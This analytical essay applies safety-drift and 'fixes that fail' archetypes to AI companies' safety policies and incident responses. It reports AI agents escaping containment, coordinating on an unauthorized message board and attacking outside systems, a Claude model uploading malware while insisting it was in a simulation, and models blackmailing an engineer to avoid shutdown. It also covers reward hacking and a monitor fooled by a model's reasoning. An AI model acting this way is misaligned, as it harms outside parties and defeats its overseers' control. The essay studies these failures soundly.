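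Five of the eight headings describe safety drift. In the loop about stagnant practices, new technology improves performance, which encourages more of it, while understanding of the risks falls further behind. Marais's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because its software mistook a spurious signal from the legs for a landing and shut off the engines. A similar lag affects AI. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, it described supporting a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks from its models. More powerful models are available before such studies finish.

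Decreasing safety consciousness is a side effect of success. When a programme prevents minor incidents, people can no longer learn from them and lose their feel for how the system fails. The engineers who worried least about the Shuttle's rubber O-ring seals relied on each joint having a second ring in case the first failed. On Challenger's last flight, in 1986, the failure of the first ring led the second to fail too. Marais suggests that organisations investigate smaller incidents as serious ones become rarer, so that they always have something to learn from.

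Complacency weakens safety standards through budget cuts. Close oversight brings the accident rate down, and after a long quiet period it looks like a waste of money. Managers cut training and inspections, but accidents don't increase at once, which seems to confirm that the cuts were safe. NASA went through this loop twice. After a launch pad fire in 1967, it built one of the best safety programmes of its time. Once the Shuttle had finished its test flights, NASA declared it operational and reduced several of its safety organisations, reasoning that routine flights needed less checking. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident called the result a "silent safety program".

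NASA then created a new safety office under an associate administrator. The extra caution faded as successful missions accumulated, and before the Columbia accident in 2003 employees had a screensaver counting down to the next construction milestone of the space station. Marais also uses this case as an example of eroding goals. A safety programme costs money immediately and takes years to show results, so managers under pressure are tempted to scale down its aims. After they do this a few times, setting lax goals becomes a habit, which adds a reinforcing loop. Managers can also keep the goal but repeatedly postpone the deadline.

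Her main remedy is an absolute standard that someone outside the organisation sets and enforces. In the worked example, this would stop S from moving.

Reporting schemes can hide all of this from managers. If a company rewards the workers who report the fewest incidents, it will get fewer reports whether or not it has fewer incidents. When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, the number fell by a factor of six. Near-collisions themselves probably didn't rise and fall this much, so the count mostly measured how safe pilots felt about reporting.

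### Anthropic's safety policy since 2023

AI companies still write many of their own safety standards, so those standards can easily become floating goals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is a good test case because the company publishes each version with notes on what changed. The policy doesn't mention archetypes, so calling any of these changes "eroding goals" is an interpretation.

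The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the policy's central promise, which was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This promise remained through version 2.2.

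Anthropic had changed a smaller standard earlier, in October 2024. It disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Missing a target and then relaxing it fits the archetype. But Anthropic's reason was that rushed evaluations are worse, and a good test every six months may well catch more problems than a poor one every three.

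In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the requirement that the next level of security withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. This may be right, but the company activated that level the same month, so the standard became easier to meet just before it took effect.

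The biggest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in version 3.0, released in February 2026, which separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, as well as Risk Reports every three to six months, some of which outside experts must review.

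Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, since a RAND report had described the strongest security standard as "currently not possible". And if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. The models of AI races discussed earlier give different predictions of how much rivals would slow down in response.

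The remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, covers two situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
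- Competitors are careful. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Even then, neither promise covers a situation where several companies have similarly capable models and some of them have weak safeguards. This is probably the most likely case, given how small the gaps between developers have been. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it hasn't promised to.

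OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

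This is a floating goal tied to a rival's performance instead of the company's own. It does not necessarily cause a downward spiral. If two companies both followed the rule honestly, each would have to stay above the other, so the weaker one could never use the rule to lower its safeguards further. The danger is a third company that follows no such rule, because the others could then lower their safeguards almost to its level. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

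Defenders of version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy argue that the company gave up less than it seems. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. People nevertheless got the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't back out of. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

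Critics see Anthropic as loosening its safety rules while it races to develop AI. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself. The article also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework, so the remaining rules do have some effect.

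The direction of the change in version 3.0 fits the eroding goals archetype, because Anthropic replaced a standard it expected to miss with commitments it called "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". The timing fits less well, since Anthropic acted before the gap appeared, whereas a floating goal follows past performance. Anthropic's openness also fits less well. It explained the change in public, so outsiders can watch the standard as well as the gap, which the board in the worked example could not do. This doesn't prevent Anthropic from changing the standard again, but it lets people object if it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section listing the thresholds that had changed since the previous report.

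Later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped guaranteeing fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. The same revision required Anthropic to disclose publicly when it redacts a report. It also clarified that the threshold for automated research is not crossed if AI progress holds steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. This narrows the test that the promises to delay depend on.

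At least one goal has held. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around its safeguards as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It finished early, in October 2026, though a company that chooses achievable goals can be expected to meet some of them.

### When rule-breaking becomes normal

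The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for a process she found in the Challenger case, which doesn't require anyone to be reckless or dishonest. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the O-rings on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same process. They identify four mechanisms:

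- Production pressure makes safety work look like friction.
- Past success creates false assurance, as when a company treats an uneventful release as proof that its tests work.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because large organisations divide up their work.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate.

The first two closely resemble eroding goals and complacency. The fourth is clearest in the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled its engineers when those engineers raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

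All three of Barkett and colleagues' main cases, Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX, ended in disaster. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. If 5 out of 100 organisations have a disaster and all 5 drifted beforehand, the risk for a drifting organisation depends on how many of the other 95 also drifted. The risk is 50% if 5 of them did, but only 8% if 57 did, hardly more than the 5% for organisations in general. A study of the 5 disasters would look the same in both cases. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it examined. This makes it more plausible that AI companies drift too, but if nearly all organisations drift, drift is a poor predictor of disaster.

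The AI evidence is ambiguous too, because a company that keeps revising its safety policy might be normalising risk or learning from experience. A proposed test is to look at the timing and direction of the revisions. They suggest learning if they follow new safety information, and normalisation if they follow competitive events, make the policy more permissive and give rivals' behaviour a larger role.

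The test gives a mixed result for Anthropic. Version 3.0 made rivals' behaviour central and loosened the main commitment, which counts as normalisation. But one of the reasons for it came from what the company had learned about safety, which was that tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. The May 2025 change fits neither category, because the event closest to it in time was the company's own deadline. The test would work better with a third category for standards that change when they are about to become burdensome.

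### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Barkett and colleagues concluded from the incident that their concern about false assurance was no longer hypothetical.

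By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case from June, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not find out until September. As with the pilots' reports, a rising count may reflect more openness rather than less safety. The delays are more worrying, because other companies and the public can't learn from an incident they haven't heard about. Anthropic's closest equivalent to the pilots' immunity is a rule that lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and protects them from retaliation, but the rule does not require the company to publish what they report.

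OpenAI also tightened its controls. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a model must pass a review before staff can use it. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

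At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The release pause probably costs more, since customers don't pay for a model they can't use. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

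These decisions count against the simplest account of drift, in which standards only fall, because a company like that would not shelve a finished model. They are consistent with the complacency loop, in which controls tighten after an accident and loosen as the memory fades. Marais describes a longer version, called "cycles of error". An organisation that has just had an accident concentrates on avoiding another, as NASA did when it grounded the Shuttle after both of its disasters. Missed opportunities then pile up until managers worry more about them than about accidents, and the next accident starts the cycle again.

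Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with the complacency loop, because the accident had happened at a rival. But the delay came four months after that accident, during a public argument about slowing down, so fear may have spread from one company to the other.

The complacency loop and a lasting change of attitude would look much the same for the first few months, and differ only after a long period without serious incidents. If OpenAI has learned from the break-in, its ban on live internet access in frontier training should survive a year or two of such quiet, or be replaced only by something that tests show is safer. If the company is in the complacency loop, it will start making exceptions because nothing has gone wrong. NASA lost Columbia seventeen years after Challenger, but AI companies release new models every few months and may forget much sooner.

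## Safety fixes that backfire or displace lasting solutions

A company that remembers an accident can still respond to it badly. The archetypes "fixes that fail" and "shifting the burden", which people often confuse, describe two ways this happens.

In fixes that fail, a problem prompts a fix, and the fix reduces the problem. This is a balancing loop, and for a while it is all that anyone sees. Later the side effect arrives and adds to the problem, so people apply more of the same fix, which creates a reinforcing loop. Suppose a remedy removes half of a problem every year, but each unit removed brings back k units a year later:

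P(t+1) = 0.5P(t) + 0.5k × P(t−1)

If the problem starts at 100, it falls to 50 in the first year, before any side effects arrive. With k = 1.2, it then rebounds to 85 and passes 100 in year seven, which is worse than if nothing had been done. With k = 0.8, it rebounds to 65 but falls to 33 by year ten. Because the problem rebounds in both cases, a rebound alone doesn't show that a fix has failed. Critics also need evidence that the fix caused the rebound and left the problem worse than it would have been without the fix.

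In the "shifting the burden" archetype, an organisation can respond to a symptom in two ways. A symptomatic fix relieves it quickly, while a fundamental solution removes the cause but takes longer and requires more resources at first. Both are balancing loops, and a reinforcing loop connects them. The quick fix removes the symptom, which reduces the pressure to find the cause. Because the cause remains, the organisation needs the quick fix again. The visible problem may never get worse, so the evidence to look for is a decline in the effort to find the cause, or in the ability to find it because the fix hides the clues.

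Marais and Leveson describe safety versions of both patterns. In their hypothetical example of unintended side effects, equipment at a plant keeps breaking down and managers blame poor maintenance. The managers write more detailed procedures and check more closely that workers follow them. This may reduce errors in a particular task, but workers see it as a sign of mistrust. Some lose motivation or follow the procedures even when they are wrong, and skilled workers leave for more interesting jobs. If managers also discipline individuals, everyone learns to hide problems. Even a remedy aimed at the root cause can backfire like this if managers have misunderstood the cause or carry out the remedy badly.

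Marais and Leveson illustrate fixing symptoms with research by John Carroll and colleagues on teams that investigate problems at nuclear plants. Despite considerable resources, the teams tended to stop at a few immediate causes, usually technical faults or human errors. Their remedies were obvious, easy to carry out and acceptable to powerful people. Marais and Leveson also describe an aircraft rudder that fails after poor maintenance. Better rudder procedures might prevent another rudder failure but would not remove the pressure from management to work faster.

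### Training models not to blackmail

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, is a good test of the "shifting the burden" archetype. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that uses tools and acts on its own.

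The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in scenarios similar to the test. This cut the average rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

Even that success could be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test may "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem" and make misalignment harder to detect. They don't name the archetype, but they are describing a symptomatic fix that hides evidence of the underlying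 problem.

However, the search for the cause continued after the fix. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills, and whether safety training had gaps. They favour the third explanation, and think that where there were gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

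This led the researchers to try training material that looked nothing like the test. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

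Kutasov and colleagues do not present this as a complete solution. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they don't expect the methods to stop reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score by cheating. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then attacked outside systems in simulations but appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader. A company relying on those tests could easily conclude that it had solved the problem.

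### Looking for causes after real attacks

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth incident. The immediate cause was a configuration error. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but someone had left the test environments connected. Like the nuclear investigators, Anthropic could have corrected the error and stopped there.

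Anthropic also investigated why the models had carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while insisting that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series but found no single root cause. In a simulated version of one incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

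Qi and colleagues think reward hacking may have contributed to recent incidents of this kind, because their model made no unauthorised attacks before they trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. Anthropic's findings complicate that explanation, because biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. The two behaviours may have different causes, since a model can pursue a high score without misreading the evidence.

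Anthropic has improved the behaviour without fully understanding it, so it could easily stop looking for the cause. Some of its new safeguards resemble the rudder procedures. Anthropic now tests models before release on a misconfigured exercise like those behind the incidents, which should help catch a repeat, but it expects that other gaps remain. One type of new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

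### When AI makes patches cheap

AI could make this temptation stronger. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, the agents had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, test them on a small open model and improve its scores on three to five safety benchmarks.

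The winning methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score; an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the details. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others, so a fix seems more likely to address the underlying problem if it has to relieve several different symptoms at once.

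The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers proposed ideas for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

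In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its version closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison is biased in Sonnet 5's favour, because it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

AI is worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to chance, although with so few pairs each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The 77% figure also comes from relatively clear cases, because the study kept only pairs with a large difference in scores and strong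 confidence after discussion. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

The two studies suggest that AI is making known failures much easier to fix, while choosing what else to study still depends on people who often disagree. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. A company could therefore report steady progress on the failures it measures while neglecting others. Neither study tested whether this happens, and easier fixes could equally free researchers to work on harder questions. Researchers could find out by tracking how much staff time and computing power companies devote to failures without benchmarks as automation spreads.

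Patches can also help people find a lasting solution. They give researchers time, and a patch that falls short can reveal something about the cause, as Anthropic's first attempt to stop blackmail did. Marais and Leveson advise organisations to stop using symptomatic fixes before applying a fundamental solution if the fixes would undermine it. But AI companies would be reckless to drop their patches now, because there is no agreed fundamental solution to replace them. Qi and colleagues say that the industry lacks a general solution even to reward hacking. Nobody can say how much sooner researchers would find a fundamental solution if they spent less time on patches, so the case that AI companies are shifting the burden remains weak.

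### Chip export controls

US export controls on AI chips are a natural candidate for the "fixes that fail" archetype. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In the balancing loop, the controls reduce chip imports, which leaves Chinese developers with less computing power. The suspected side effect is that these developers buy from domestic manufacturers instead, and that domestic chips therefore improve faster than they would have in an open market.

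Both effects can occur without the policy backfiring. Suppose that without controls, Chinese developers would start with 100 units of computing power, 20 of them from domestic chips, and their total would grow by 40% a year. Suppose also that controls stop all imports but speed up domestic production. If domestic supply grows by 50% a year, it takes about 23 years to match the total China would have had without controls. If it grows by 70% a year, it takes about eight years, and after five years China still has only about half the computing power it would have had. Someone who expects the decisive period in AI to end within those five years could therefore support the controls while accepting critics' claims about domestic chips.

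It is too early to call chip export controls a fix that fails. Neither a chip shortage in China nor the growth of its chip industry proves whether the controls work in the long run. It is hard to tell how much of that growth the controls caused, since China was subsidising the industry long before 2022. The quality of Chinese models is an even less direct measure, because distillation or better algorithms could help them catch up even if the controls were severely limiting computing power.

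### Can more regulation mean less control?

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes a broader argument that rules can undermine their own purpose. As regulation and AI systems become more complex, an organisation may acquire more committees, policies and audits but lose practical control over its AI. Frimpong proposes four mechanisms:

- Authority fragments as legal, compliance, technical and other teams each take part of the job.
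- Committees and ethics policies become symbolic because they have no power over decisions.
- Control moves to outside suppliers, while the organisation remains accountable for the results.
- Authority becomes paralysed as responsibilities and procedures pile up.

Authority over a bank's lending model can be split among engineers who run the system, compliance staff who interpret the rules, lawyers who manage liability and another team that oversees the data. If the model starts making bad decisions, it may be unclear who can switch it off. This would fit the "fixes that fail" archetype only if the loss of control also led to more rules of the same kind, as breakdowns did in the imagined plant.

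Frimpong presents an argument without data and says that the work does not test cause and effect. Some of the lost control may have nothing to do with regulation. A bank might buy AI from a supplier because building its own is too expensive, and it would then have limited control over the system under any rules. Loss of control to suppliers also applies less to frontier developers, which build their own models. A useful test would compare similar organisations before and after a new rule that covers only some of them, and measure how quickly each can stop a faulty system rather than how many committees it has.

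*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) raises the related concern that companies can comply with risk-based rules while moving or hiding the harm. For example, a company might split a high-risk system into parts that each fall below a regulatory threshold. A rule could plausibly fail this way, but displacing harm does not always increase the total. A rule that prevents ten accidents in one place and causes three elsewhere still reduces the total by seven.

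These arguments may conflict with Marais's advice that outsiders should set and enforce absolute safety standards, but less so if regulators specify a result instead of a procedure. A rule that a company must be able to shut down any model within a minute gives the company a reason to decide who has the authority to do so. A rule that five departments must approve a shutdown could have the opposite effect.
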